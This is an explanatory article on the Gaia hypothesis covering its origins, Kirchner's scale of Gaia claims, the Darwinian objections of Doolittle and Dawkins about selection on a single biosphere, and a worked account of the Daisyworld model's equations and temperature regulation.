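# The Gaia hypothesis and whether ecosystems can be goal-directed wholes

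## What does the Gaia hypothesis claim?

The Gaia hypothesis is the proposal that living things, together with the air, water and rock around them, form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. James Lovelock, a British scientist and inventor, published it under that name in 1972 and developed it over the next few years with the American biologist Lynn Margulis. Scientists have argued ever since about the evidence for it and about what it claims.

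Some of the confusion about Gaia comes from the terminology. The biosphere is all the living things on a planet, and Gaia is the biosphere plus the parts of the Earth it interacts with. Gaia in this sense plainly exists, since organisms and their surroundings affect one another. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) distinguish this system from the Gaia hypothesis, which is that the behaviour of the whole system generally benefits life. The hypothesis could be false even though the system exists.

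### From Mars to the Earth

The idea grew out of NASA's search for life on Mars. According to Bauman (1998), in *The Feasibility of a Testable Gaia Hypothesis*, NASA invited Lovelock in 1961 to help analyse lunar soil and soon moved him to the instruments that would look for Martian life. His colleagues planned to search the soil of Mars for microbes or for products of life such as proteins. Lovelock doubted that Martian life would respond to tests modelled on life on Earth, and he wanted a sign that any living thing would leave. Living things must take in raw materials and get rid of waste, and on a planet without oceans they must use the air for both. An inhabited planet should therefore have a chemically odd atmosphere. Dian Hitchcock, a philosopher whom NASA employed to check the logic of the proposed experiments, liked the idea and worked on it with him.

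Hitchcock and Lovelock (1967) tested the method on Earth by asking whether an observer could infer life from the air alone. Their best evidence was methane, which makes up about 1.5 parts per million of an atmosphere that is one-fifth oxygen. Methane oxidises high in the atmosphere, and the reaction does not run backwards. Rebuilding a methane molecule in oxygen-rich air takes at least four steps, and at each step the half-made molecule would almost certainly meet oxygen or ultraviolet light before it met its next ingredient. Something at the surface must therefore supply methane continuously, and Hitchcock and Lovelock knew of no lifeless source nearly large enough. They also argued that oxygen needs a living source, because if methane lasts no more than a thousand years in the air, its oxidation uses up oxygen about a hundred times faster than sunlight can release it by splitting water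 vapour. They considered this argument weaker because it relied on models of how air moves.

Hitchcock and Lovelock explicitly set aside the question of how life regulates the amount of oxygen, and claimed only that the present air is evidence of present life. Infrared astronomy in 1966 showed that the atmosphere of Mars was mostly carbon dioxide and close to chemical equilibrium (the state in which the gases have no further tendency to react). Lovelock and Watson (1982) wrote that, on the new theory, nobody should expect such a planet to bear life.

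Lovelock (2003) recalled that in 1965, while working on the Mars programme, he wondered what could keep the Earth's unstable mixture of atmospheric gases constant and what had kept its climate tolerable. His answer, given in a short 1972 letter quoted by Bauman, was that early life "acquired the capacity to control the global environment to suit its needs". He had first called this idea "Biocybernetic Universal System Tendency/Homeostasis", but the novelist William Golding suggested naming it after Gaia, the Greek goddess of the Earth.

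### "By and for the biosphere"

Two years later, Lovelock and Margulis (1974) gave the fullest early statement of the hypothesis in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*. They proposed that the world's organisms can act as a single entity to regulate the chemistry of the air, the acidity of the surface and possibly the climate.

Homeostasis means keeping a quantity, such as temperature, within a narrow range despite disturbance. A thermostat does this by turning the boiler on when a room cools below the setting and off when the room has warmed up again. This is a negative feedback, because the drop in temperature sets off effects that reduce the drop. A positive feedback enlarges the change. If a planet cools, for example, ice spreads and reflects more sunlight to space, which cools the planet further. A planet has homeostasis only if its negative feedbacks outweigh its positive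 ones across the disturbances it undergoes.

Lovelock and Margulis preferred to compare the Earth to the human body, whose core temperature holds steady while the surroundings range from 0 to 45°C. They suspected that the Earth likewise controls the chemical composition of its air, oceans and soil, the acidity of its surface and seas, and the temperature of the belt between latitudes 45° north and south.

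The phrase "by the biosphere" means that the biosphere itself does the regulating, which was an important part of the claim in 1974. Microbes make ammonia, a gas that traps heat and could have warmed the young Earth. But Lovelock and Margulis thought that "blind" production would not have been enough, because a failure of supply, or the evolution of a vigorous ammonia-eater, could have started an irreversible cooling. They concluded that there must be "a system able to sense the trend" and act against it, as a thermostat does.

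The phrase "for the biosphere" names a beneficiary and also seems to imply a purpose. The atmosphere, they wrote, "appears to be a contrivance specifically constituted for a set of purposes". They asked what each gas is for, as a physiologist might ask what the clotting protein fibrinogen does in blood. Methane production takes as much as 5% of the energy that the biosphere captures by photosynthesis. They suggested that methane's function might be to carry hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where the hydrogen escapes to space, which helps sustain the oxygen level. In their account, ammonia neutralises acids and keeps rain near pH 8. They could only guess that nitrous oxide has some role in the ozone layer.

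Lovelock and Margulis granted that outside the Gaia hypothesis, questions about a gas's planetary function would be "circular and illogical". If a gas has such a function only on the assumption that Gaia is real, then a list of plausible functions is not evidence that Gaia is real, and the case has to rest on facts that anyone would accept. They were also fairly modest about the idea, which they offered "at least for entertainment" and as a source of new questions.

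Lovelock presented the idea to general readers in his 1979 book *Gaia: A New Look at Life on Earth*, and evolutionary biologists then attacked this version. He later moved away from the language of purposes. His definition in *The Ages of Gaia* has the feedbacks running "automatically and unconsciously" (reproduced in the University of Michigan's *A Goddess of the Earth?*, 2017). Lovelock (1989) acknowledged that the early papers' wording was "sometimes poetic, rather than scientific".

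### The facts to be explained

**Liquid water under a brightening Sun.** Stars like the Sun grow brighter with age. Lovelock and Margulis estimated that the Sun had brightened by at least 30%, and possibly 100%, since life began; Lovelock and Watson later assumed a young Sun about 25% dimmer than today's. Lovelock and Margulis estimated that with an atmosphere of nitrogen and roughly the present amount of carbon dioxide, the early Earth would have been about −5°C, and colder still once ice and snow reflected more sunlight. But sedimentary rocks go back 3.8 billion years, and life has persisted. In 1974 they concluded that the oceans had never frozen and that the mean temperature had never risen above 50°C. Geologists now recognise episodes of global ice, but liquid water and life never disappeared altogether, and that still needs explaining.

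**Air far from equilibrium.** Lovelock and Margulis compared the Earth with its neighbours and with an imaginary lifeless Earth, whose values they interpolated between those of Mars and Venus. Their figures, in millibars of pressure and as good as the measurements of 1974 allowed, were these:

| Gas | Venus | Mars | Earth without life (estimate) | Earth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 90,000 | 5 | 300 | 0.3 |
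| Nitrogen | 1,000 | 0.05 | 30 | 780 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 210 |

The rarer gases are further from chemical equilibrium. Lovelock and Margulis calculated that the coexistence of methane and oxygen in the air departs from equilibrium chemistry by some 30 orders of magnitude. Boyle (2025), in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, illustrates this disequilibrium with a thought experiment. If a sample of the Earth's air were sealed in a container with some surface rock for ten thousand years, both would change considerably, whereas Martian air and rock would change very little.

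The geochemist Ian Kaplan objected in 1975 that disequilibrium does not require life, since certain meteorites and Moon rocks contain both oxidised and reduced minerals. Lovelock and Watson answered that a solid can preserve such a mixture for aeons, whereas reactive gases disappear unless something replaces them. Methane, for example, lasts about ten years in the air. Their answer seems right, but it establishes only that there is a continuing supply, not that anything adjusts the supply when the amount in the air drifts.

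**The recycling of scarce nutrients.** Organisms need carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus, sulphur and a range of trace elements. Boyle points out that the quantity of an element within the biosphere, relative to its inflow from outside, is far greater than one would expect without life. In *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025) attribute this recycling to microbes, whose different metabolisms link up into loops that stop scarce elements from ending up in forms that life cannot use. For example, according to Lovelock and Margulis, nitrogen gas on a lifeless Earth would slowly combine with oxygen and end up as nitrate dissolved in the sea. Bacteria turn the nitrate back into gas.

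**Stabilising feedbacks.** Advocates of Gaia also point to negative feedbacks on oxygen, greenhouse gases and nutrients. Both sides have closely studied the feedback that keeps the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in the surface ocean near the ratio in the bodies of plankton. When nitrogen runs low, only nitrogen fixers, microbes that can use nitrogen gas directly, can grow, and their growth brings the nitrogen back up. Living things therefore stabilise the sea's chemistry, though each microbe is only growing where its competitors can't. Boyle says the disagreement is partly one of interpretation, since critics see the stabilisation as a by-product of life that nothing selected for, and ask what the word Gaia adds to the observation that life and its environment affect each other.

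### From the self-evident to the speculative

By the late 1980s, "Gaia" referred to claims of very different strength. Kirchner (1989), in *The Gaia hypothesis*, sorted them on a scale from self-evident to highly speculative, and this scale is still the most useful guide to what people are arguing about.

The weakest claim is that organisms influence the air, the water and the rocks. New World Encyclopedia's *Gaia theory* gives its usual name, "influential Gaia", and nobody denies it. A slightly stronger, coevolutionary claim is that life changes its surroundings, the changed surroundings alter the further evolution of life, and this coupling produces feedback loops. Kirchner thought this claim straightforward and important. But it doesn't specify the direction of the feedback, so it would hold even on a planet whose organisms repeatedly wrecked their own climate.

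The homeostatic claim is that biological processes keep climate and surface chemistry stable and within limits that life can stand. The optimising claim is stronger still. Lovelock and Watson still endorsed it in 1982, when they described the Earth's surface as held "at an optimum by and for the biosphere". The strongest claim is that the system does all this on purpose, or at least that its function is regulation for life's benefit.

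Kirchner found the speculative versions of Gaia intriguing but untestable as metaphors, and he called them "ill-defined, unparsimonious, and unfalsifiable" as hypotheses. Kirchner (2003) repeated that Gaia had been a fruitful source of hypotheses, but complained that its supporters were slow to notice how often data refuted those hypotheses.

The optimising version has a weakness, evident in the early papers, because conditions can only be optimal for particular organisms. Lovelock and Margulis called the first free oxygen a catastrophic air pollutant, which must have destroyed a vast range of species and driven others permanently into airless mud, but it suited the ancestors of animals. Lovelock and Watson argued that the present temperature is near the optimum for the present biosphere, but their argument assumes that life controls the climate, so it cannot support that assumption. By 1989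 Lovelock still claimed regulation but no longer an optimum, saying only that the surface stays in a state "tolerable for the biota".

### The version in dispute

Boyle has tried to give the Gaia hypothesis a definition strong enough to be worth debating. In his version, the hypothesis proposes that Earth has a planetary-scale system of dynamically maintained chemical disequilibrium that promotes habitability and is caused by life. Habitability here means conditions in which life as a whole, rather than any one species, can survive and flourish over the long term, so the definition avoids the problem about oxygen.

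A pond or forest that regulates itself falls outside the hypothesis because it isn't planetary. The habitability condition separates the hypothesis from the claim that life and its environment coevolve, which could be true even if organisms made the planet less habitable. The regulation must also depend on life, because lifeless systems can have stabilising feedbacks too. For example, carbon dioxide reacts with silicate rocks, which removes it from the air. The reaction speeds up in a warmer climate, so a warming planet loses carbon dioxide, traps less heat and cools again. James Walker and colleagues proposed this mechanism in 1981 as pure geochemistry. If it alone stabilised the Earth's temperature, the regulation would not be the kind that the Gaia hypothesis claims.

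Lovelock and Watson replied that the thermostat on the actual Earth depends on soil bacteria, which keep carbon dioxide in the soil at 10 to 40 times its level in the air and so speed up the weathering of rock. Without life, they estimated, atmospheric carbon dioxide would rise to about 1% and the planet would warm by more than 20°C. The estimate is rough because their simple model left out ice and clouds, but it compares the Earth as it is with a similar planet without life, as Boyle's definition requires.

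Boyle predicts from the definition that wherever life lasts on another planet, it will come with a planetary disequilibrium like ours. A lasting biosphere under a near-equilibrium atmosphere would refute the hypothesis, so the prediction partly answers Kirchner's complaint. However, finding life together with disequilibrium would fit "influential Gaia" just as well as the hypothesis.

So the dispute is about the claims from the middle of Kirchner's scale upwards. Nobody disputes that life influences the planet, and few people still defend the claim that life keeps conditions optimal. People disagree about whether life tends to keep the Earth as a whole habitable, and why it would.

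That disagreement contains two questions. The first is whether the system regulates itself, meaning that when something pushes temperature or oxygen away from its usual range, processes that depend on life push it back. Geological evidence bears on this, as do models such as Daisyworld, an imaginary planet of black and white daisies whose growth steadies its temperature. The second is whether regulation, if it happens, is something the system is *for*. A thermostat is for holding a room's temperature because somebody built it to do that, and sweating is for cooling the body because natural selection favoured bodies that cooled themselves. The weathering of rock on a lifeless planet would also steady the temperature, but it wouldn't be for anything. Nobody built the Earth, and evolutionary biologists objected that a planet without rivals or offspring cannot owe its traits to natural selection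 either. If they are right, Gaia may still regulate itself, but the "for" in "by and for the biosphere" needs some other source or should be dropped.

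## Why did critics say a biosphere cannot evolve by natural selection?

The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle read Lovelock's *Gaia* when it came out in 1979. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2022) recalls that the book "both delighted and infuriated" him, because he found its picture of life on Earth charming but its grasp of natural selection badly wrong. He wrote a review for the *New York Review of Books*, which turned it down. His friend Margulis then helped him place it in *CoEvolution Quarterly*, the successor to the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which published it in 1981 as "Is Nature Really Motherly?", followed by replies from Margulis and Lovelock. A year later, Richard Dawkins criticised Gaia in *The Extended Phenotype*. Arthur and Wilkinson point out that his critique was only three pages long, but biologists and philosophers still argue over it.

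In a passage that Boyle quotes, Doolittle noted that Lovelock avoided crediting the Earth with foresight by assuming that natural selection had produced Gaia. As Doolittle read him, Lovelock held that selection had shaped the organisms that make and consume carbon dioxide, oxygen and methane so that together they keep the planet fit for life, much as it has shaped individual bees so that together they hold their hive at a steady temperature. Doolittle thought this committed Lovelock to a claim he had not spelled out, that organisms that help to maintain Gaia "have a greater probability of leaving offspring than those which do not", and he saw no reason to believe that they do.

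### Lewontin's recipe

Biologists usually state the requirements of natural selection in the form that the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave them. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, now often called Lewontin's recipe:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
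3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population that meets all three conditions will evolve. Lewontin stressed that little else is required. Offspring can resemble their parents because of genes or because of culture. Individuals don't have to compete for scarce resources, since two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still evolve if one strain divides faster. The "individuals" can also be genes, whole populations, species or even ecosystems. So being large or made of many species doesn't disqualify the Earth's biosphere.

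Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, writes the recipe as a product. If *Z* is some trait, the change in its average value that selection causes is

change in average *Z* = *H*² × *β* × Var(*Z*)

Var(*Z*) is the variation in the trait, *β* is the slope that relates an individual's fitness to its trait, and *H*² measures how closely offspring resemble their parents. If any of the three is zero, natural selection does not change the trait.

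Let *Z* be the strength with which a biosphere corrects its own temperature. Earth has only one biosphere, so *Z* has a single value and no variance. Finding *β* would require comparing the fates of biospheres that regulate strongly and weakly, and finding *H*² would require parent and offspring biospheres. Neither is possible with only one biosphere, so the Earth fails every step of the recipe. Its biosphere has changed over time, and some of Gaia's defenders argue that its successive states can stand in for competing biospheres, but on Lewontin's terms they are stages in the life of one individual.

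Organisms on Earth, by contrast, meet all three conditions, and nobody doubts that selection acts on them. A defender of Gaia could therefore look for selection among biospheres or argue that selection among organisms within one biosphere produces regulation of the whole, and Dawkins considered both possibilities.

### No rival biospheres

Dawkins held that words like "function" and "adaptation" have a definite meaning in biology only because natural selection gives them one. In a passage quoted by Meynell and Lopez in *Gaia – The Earth is an Organism*, he argued that animals have good temperature control because individuals with better control passed on more genes than those with worse control. The Earth could have acquired its controls in the same way only if there had been rival Gaias, presumably on other planets. The universe would then be full of "dead planets whose homeostatic regulation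 systems had failed", with a few well-regulated survivors such as the Earth.

Some biologists now find this criticism unfair. Donoghue and colleagues write that critiques of this kind "bordered on parody" because they attributed to Lovelock a competition among planets that he had never proposed. But Dawkins was explaining what the comparison with an organism would commit Lovelock to, and said that Lovelock might well reject it. A beehive, for example, can have adaptations as a hive because there are many hives, some keep their brood at a better temperature than others, and the successful ones send out swarms that found new hives. If only one hive remained, its bees might go on regulating its temperature, but there would be no selection among hives.

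### No offspring

Dawkins added that even a universe full of planets would not be enough for natural selection. Successful planets would also have to reproduce by seeding new planets with copies of their life forms. This is a separate requirement because many biospheres could differ in how long they last without any of them having descendants.

Darwinians emphasize reproduction because it helps complex traits evolve. When an improvement makes its bearers leave more offspring, the improved type becomes common, and the next improvement has many more bearers in which to arise. Bourrat describes this as a change in the background against which new mutations occur. Biologists call the process cumulative selection and use it to explain organs such as the eye. If biospheres only die or survive, the dead ones disappear, but no biosphere ever passes on a good way of regulating temperature for others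 to improve. The main question between Gaia's defenders and its critics is now whether lasting longer can have some of the same effect without reproduction.

A biosphere, or at least an ecosystem, might be said to reproduce in a looser sense, as when a burnt forest grows back. According to Doolittle (2025), a later article also called *Darwinizing Gaia*, the philosopher Elliott Sober suggested something similar. On Sober's account, a new community descends from however many communities supplied its members, much as a child descends from two parents. Doolittle objects that a community can have too many parents. If the trees of a new forest come from one place, its fungi from another and its insects from several more, the forest need not resemble any particular old one, so there is nothing for selection among forests to pass on. He quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as saying that "if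 there are too many parents there are no parents at all". Doolittle considers the lack of reproduction to be the real problem with Gaia as Lovelock first presented it.

### Organisms that take the benefit without paying

Dawkins expected Lovelock to answer that Gaia could have evolved through ordinary selection among the organisms on one planet, without selection between planets. He doubted that anyone could build a working model of this, since it would have "all the notorious difficulties of 'group selection'". Group selection is the idea that a trait can spread because it benefits the group, even if it harms the individual that has it.

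In a published review of a paper that claimed to have answered Dawkins, Boyle (2024) imagines a gene whose product helps clouds form. Suppose a marine microbe with this gene uses energy to make a gas that seeds clouds, which cool an ocean that would otherwise be too warm. A mutation then switches the gene off in one cell. The mutant saves that energy and still benefits from the clouds its neighbours make. Boyle asks why this mutant should not displace the original.

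Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cooler water lets every cell leave 10% more descendants per generation, but that making the gas reduces this gain to 9%. A maker's fitness is then 1.09 and a non-maker's is 1.10. A larger benefit would slow the makers' decline but could never reverse it, because the non-makers would get it too. If there is one non-maker to every million makers at the start, the two types are equally common after about 1,500 generations, or roughly four years for a microbe that divides once a day. After that the makers become rare, the clouds thin out, and the water warms for every cell, including the non-makers. An individual cell would never leave more descendants by starting to make the gas again.

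Dawkins argued that organisms that make sacrifices for the good of the ecosystem will tend to reproduce less than rivals that exploit their "public-spirited colleagues". Lewontin had compared the same problem in animal populations to a run on a bank. If the bank is short of funds, each depositor does best by withdrawing at once, but if they all do so, the bank closes and they all lose.

One known way around the problem is kin selection, in which a gene spreads because its bearers help relatives who carry the same gene. Lewontin gives W. D. Hamilton's condition for this as *K* > 1/*r*, where *K* is the benefit to the recipient divided by the cost to the helper and *r* is the genetic correlation between the two. Between full siblings *r* is one half, so helping spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. But clouds shade relatives and non-relatives alike. Unless they stay over the patch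 of sea where their makers' descendants live, *r* is close to zero and no realistic benefit is large enough.

Selection among groups can also sometimes outweigh selection within them. Lewontin's best example was myxoma, a virus that Australia introduced to control its rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Some years later, researchers tested virus from wild rabbits on laboratory rabbits and found that it had become milder. Mildness gave a virus particle no advantage over others in the same rabbit. But mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits and don't bite dead ones, so a population of viruses that quickly killed its host died with it. Biologists have become much more comfortable with such cases since 1982. Multilevel selection theory, which allows selection to act on genes, organisms and groups at once, is now respectable. Bourrat notes that Dawkins was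 writing before this change, as do Meynell and Lopez.

The change helps Gaia less than it may seem to. Mild myxoma spread because there were many rabbits, each with its own group of viruses, and the virulent strains kept killing their hosts. All the microbes on Earth share one atmosphere, so for effects on the global climate there is, as Arthur and Wilkinson observe, only one group. However, the argument about cheats applies only to contributions that reduce the contributor's fitness. If the cooling gas were waste, a mutant that stopped releasing it would gain no advantage, so selection would not remove the organisms that make it.

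### Effects that are too slow and too widely shared

Selection would not favour contributions that carry no disadvantage either, because a microbe that cools the planet cools it equally for its competitors. Doolittle's review was mostly about this mismatch between the scale of the climate and the scale on which organisms compete. He described Gaia as a symbiosis of global dimensions and pointed out that partners will behave responsibly only if something penalises irresponsible behaviour. In a passage quoted by Meynell and Lopez, he estimated that the penalty "will not be felt for thousands or millions of years". By then, he argued, irresponsible mutants with a temporary advantage would have replaced every responsible member of the species. In the example of the cloud-makers, this took only a few years.

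Lewontin had given the general reason eleven years earlier. The speed of evolution depends on how fast the units under selection are born and die, and a population usually outlasts many generations of its members. Selection among populations is therefore nearly always weaker than selection among individuals. It works best where populations are small and short-lived, as with the virus in its rabbits, and a planetary climate is at the opposite extreme in both size and lifespan.

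The same mismatch means that selection can favour organisms that harm the planet. Boyle points out that a genotype with a local advantage can spread and cause a global collapse in habitability, with nothing checking its growth until it is too late. The microbes that first filled the air with oxygen may be a real example, since they flourished while their waste poisoned other species. Organisms often alter their surroundings to their own advantage, which biologists call niche construction. Beavers build dams because dams help beavers, and the genes involved benefit within the beaver's lifetime. But the dams aren't built to benefit the trees that beavers fell, and Boyle sees no reason why local engineering of this sort should add up to a climate that suits life in general.

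### Functions, by-products and sorting

If these arguments are right, whatever organisms do to steady the planet is a by-product of what they do to survive and reproduce. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, explain the distinction between functions and by-products with the courtship dance of the bird of paradise. The dance's function is to attract mates, because selection favoured dancing for that effect. The dance also attracts predators, but that is a by-product, because dancing evolved in spite of it.

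A by-product can also appear at a higher level than the trait that causes it. An earthworm burrows for its own benefit, but its burrows let air into the soil, which increases the mass of soil microbes, which in turn allows a greater diversity of plants. The plant community benefits, but that isn't why the worm burrows. Lovelock's question about what methane is *for* would then be like asking what soil aeration is for. A useful effect is a function only if it helps to explain why the trait evolved or why it remains.

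Selection on individuals can similarly be mistaken for selection on species. Hermida and Okasha suppose that grey squirrels forage better than red squirrels and eventually drive them to extinction. The red squirrels die out because individual greys outcompete individual reds, not because of luck or because selection acted on the species. Biologists call this species sorting.

Hermida and Okasha contrast the squirrel example with a hypothesis about sex. Some animal species reproduce asexually, and they may lack the genetic variation they would need to adapt when the environment suddenly changes. If such species die out more often for this reason, there is real selection among species, because competition between individuals doesn't explain the pattern. A species' fate always depends on its members, so the question is whether selection among those members explains why species with a certain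 trait last longer or leave more daughter species. It does in the squirrel example, but not in the hypothesis about sex.

This analysis is useful to Gaia's defenders. Suppose that in some species selection favours young animals that leave their birthplace, perhaps because they avoid inbreeding. As a by-product, these species come to occupy wider ranges. If species with wide ranges then go extinct less often, or split more often into new species, wide ranges will become more common among related species. Hermida and Okasha hold that a wide range now has a function for the species, such as protecting it from extinction, because selection among species explains why the trait is present. It has this function even though it began as a by-product of what was good for individuals.

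Showing that the planet's stabilising feedbacks began as by-products is not enough to refute Gaia, because mutations also begin as accidents. The objection succeeds only if nothing selects among those by-products at the level of the biosphere. The main issues are therefore that the biosphere doesn't belong to a population and has no offspring. Hermida and Okasha are willing to drop the requirement for offspring, but they insist on a population.

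### The first replies

Margulis and Lovelock answered Doolittle in the same issue of the magazine. According to Boyle, Lovelock appealed to emergent phenomena in the climate, patterns that belong to the whole system and to none of its parts. Margulis argued that Darwinians underestimated the sources of variation in evolution, and that symbiosis blurs the boundaries of what selection acts on. She was the leading advocate of the theory, by then well supported, that some structures inside complex cells descend from free-living bacteria.

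Neither reply dealt with Doolittle's question, which was whether organisms that help to maintain Gaia leave more descendants. Lovelock may have been right that stability can emerge from the whole system, but that doesn't explain why mutants that save resources by not helping wouldn't undermine it. Margulis had a stronger case, since bacteria that once competed now live inside one cell and depend on each other. But these bacteria are passed on together when the cell divides, so one that ruins the cell also ruins its own chance of being passed on. The members of the biosphere aren't passed on together in this way.

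The exchange still had some effect on Lovelock. In *1981*, a chapter of their edition of the letters between Lovelock and Margulis, Clarke and Dutreuil (2022) report that he blamed haste for his brusque reply. Later in 1981 the geochemist H. D. Holland told him at a meeting that Gaia was "Panglossian", after the Voltaire character who believes that everything is for the best, a jibe Doolittle had already used. Lovelock wrote to Margulis that they needed a definitive statement of the theory that would dispose of the "Mother Earth notions for which I admit some guilt" and discuss how species evolve by natural selection in an environment that their evolution changes. Daisyworld, the model he and Andrew Watson published in 1983, was his attempt at a proper answer. Arthur and Wilkinson complain that nearly all the evolutionary critics ignored the modelling that followed.

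### What the objection leaves open

Doolittle and Dawkins argued that the planet cannot have *adaptations*, which leaves open whether it is stable. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia*, Doolittle (2019) says that traditional Darwinians never thought global stabilising feedbacks impossible, only that they would be "fortuitous byproducts". He also says that he and Dawkins were wrong to rule out adaptation, arguing that a population does exist and that persistence can count as well as reproduction. His critics dispute both claims as applied to Gaia, but a reader who rejects them can still believe that life steadies the climate.

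Meynell and Lopez think Dawkins's argument shows that the Earth isn't a Darwinian individual, meaning a member of a population on which selection acts. They hold that this doesn't rule out the Earth being an organism, because something could be an organism without being a Darwinian individual. Arthur and Wilkinson argue that a theory of Gaia has to be consistent with natural selection, just as it has to be consistent with thermodynamics, but doesn't have to follow from natural selection.

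That leaves the possibility that the Earth regulates itself through by-products alone. The biologist Tyler Volk accepts this and still calls the result Gaia, whereas Hermida and Okasha think that accepting it means giving up the hypothesis. Boyle worries that it explains too little. If regulation simply emerges from feedbacks, why did it not emerge on Mars and Venus? Hermida and Okasha reply that size, sunlight and starting atmosphere can account for the early differences between the three planets, and that any planet warmed by a star will settle into some steady state, with or without life. In their view, if anything about the Earth calls for a Gaian explanation, it is that its steady states have been habitable for some four billion years.

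## Can organisms regulate a planet without selection among planets?

Dawkins had doubted that anyone could build a working model in which ordinary selection among organisms keeps a planet fit for life. Two years after the exchange with Doolittle, Andrew Watson and Lovelock published one in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (1983). They described an imaginary planet called Daisyworld and warned readers that it was not a model of the Earth. They thought the real biosphere was too complicated to put into equations, so they designed a world with one environmental variable and two species that strongly affect each other through that variable.

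### The equations of Daisyworld

Daisyworld orbits a star that slowly brightens, as the Sun does. It has no clouds and hardly any greenhouse effect, so its temperature depends only on how much sunlight arrives and how much the surface reflects. Bare ground reflects 50% of the light, "black" daisies reflect 25% and "white" daisies reflect 75%. Both species grow best at 22.5°C and stop growing at 5°C and at 40°C. A parabola joins these points, so a patch of daisies at temperature *t* has the growth rate

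*g* = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − *t*)²

which is 1 at the optimum and 0 at either limit.

Daisies spread by seeding bare ground, and they die at a constant rate of 0.3. If *B*, *W* and *x* are the fractions of the planet under black daisies, white daisies and bare ground, then

rate of change of *B* = *B* × (*x* × *g* − 0.3)

and *W* follows the same rule, with *g* worked out at the white daisies' own temperature. The reflectivity of the whole planet is the average over the three surfaces:

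*A* = 0.25*B* + 0.5*x* + 0.75*W*

The planet's average temperature *T* settles where the heat it radiates equals the sunlight it absorbs:

σ × (*T* + 273)⁴ = 917 × *L* × (1 − *A*)

Here σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), 917 is the sunlight in watts per square metre at a standard brightness, and *L* is the star's brightness relative to that standard. Lastly, dark patches are warmer than pale ones. In the simplified form that Watson and Lovelock used, a patch has the temperature

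*t* = *T* + 20 × (*A* − reflectivity of the patch)

The number 20 represents how well heat stays where it falls. If it were zero, the wind would spread the heat evenly, and black and white daisies would always grow equally fast.

### Where the temperature settles

When both species are alive and their areas have stopped changing, *x* × *g* equals 0.3 for each of them. They seed the same bare ground, so they must have the same growth rate. The growth curve is symmetrical, so two patches at different temperatures can grow equally fast only if one is as far above 22.5°C as the other is below it. The last equation gives a gap between them of 20 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 10 degrees. The black daisies end up at 27.5°C and the white daisies at 17.5°C, however bright the star is. They return to these temperatures after a disturbance although, as Watson and Lovelock put it, "no physically real reference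 temperature exists within the system".

At 5 degrees from the optimum the growth rate is 0.918. Bare ground must then take up 0.3 ÷ 0.918, or about 33% of the planet, and daisies cover the other 67%. The star's brightness changes only the mixture of colours. Solving the equations at three brightnesses gives the following figures, rounded:

| Brightness *L* | Average temperature without daisies | Average temperature with daisies | Black cover | White cover |
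|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6°C | 24.6°C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9°C | 21.8°C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9°C | 20.1°C | 10% | 58% |

The lifeless planet warms by 30 degrees over this range, while the living one cools by between 4 and 5.

If the star's brightness rises suddenly from 1.0 to 1.05, the planet's average temperature jumps from 21.8°C to 25.5°C before any daisy has grown or died. The black patches are now at 31.1°C, where black daisies have a growth rate of only 0.76, and the white patches are at 21.1°C, where white daisies have a growth rate of 0.99. With a third of the ground bare, black daisies lose about 5% of their area per unit of time and white daisies gain about 2.5%. The planet therefore reflects more light and cools until the two species again grow equally fast. The average temperature is then 21.3°C, slightly lower than before the star brightened.

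The local temperatures explain this drop in temperature, which Watson and Lovelock called "rather surprising". Black daisies stay at 27.5°C and white daisies at 17.5°C, and with these reflectivities the bare ground between them stays at 22.5°C. The planet's average temperature is the average of these three, weighted by area. As the star brightens, white daisies replace black ones, so more of the planet is at 17.5°C and less is at 27.5°C. The daisies hold their own temperatures constant, and the planet's average stays within a few degrees as a side effect.

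The daisies can regulate the temperature only within limits. In *Daisyworld*, a review of 25 years of work on the model, Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) give an exact solution by the mathematician Peter Saunders in which the two species coexist at brightnesses between 0.75 and 1.38. Above that range the black daisies die out, and the white daisies can only slow the warming because they have no darker species left to replace. In the simplified equations, the average temperature rises from about 19°C to 31°C as the brightness rises to 1.56. At that point the white daisies are too hot, and any loss of white cover warms the planet and causes further losses. The white daisies collapse, and the planet heats to about 62°C.

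Dimming the star slightly does not bring the daisies back. A few white seeds can't cool a bare planet, so they can grow only if it is already cool enough, which requires a brightness below about 1.22. Between 1.22 and 1.56, the planet can be either alive or dead depending on its history, an effect known as hysteresis. Something similar happens at the cold end, where black daisies first take hold at a brightness of about 0.72 and quickly warm the planet from 3°C to 24°C. So regulation in Daisyworld fails with very little warning, and the failure is hard to reverse.

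### Two populations pulling in opposite directions

Daisyworld is an example of what physiologists call rein control. A rein can pull a horse's head to one side but can't push it back, so a rider needs two. Similarly, a heater can hold a room at 22.5°C if the weather outside is always colder, but a room that is sometimes too hot also needs a cooler. Black daisies, which can only warm Daisyworld, grow faster when it gets too cold, and white daisies, which can only cool it, grow faster when it gets too hot.

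Wood and colleagues distinguish this simple form from the original Daisyworld, in which the reins also interfere with each other because black and white daisies compete for the same bare ground. In 2004 the computer scientist Inman Harvey built a simpler version that removed the competition by giving each colour its own bed, with heat leaking between the two. It still regulated temperature, although the average rose slightly as the sun brightened, whereas in the original it fell. So regulation requires neither the competition nor the original model's cooling.

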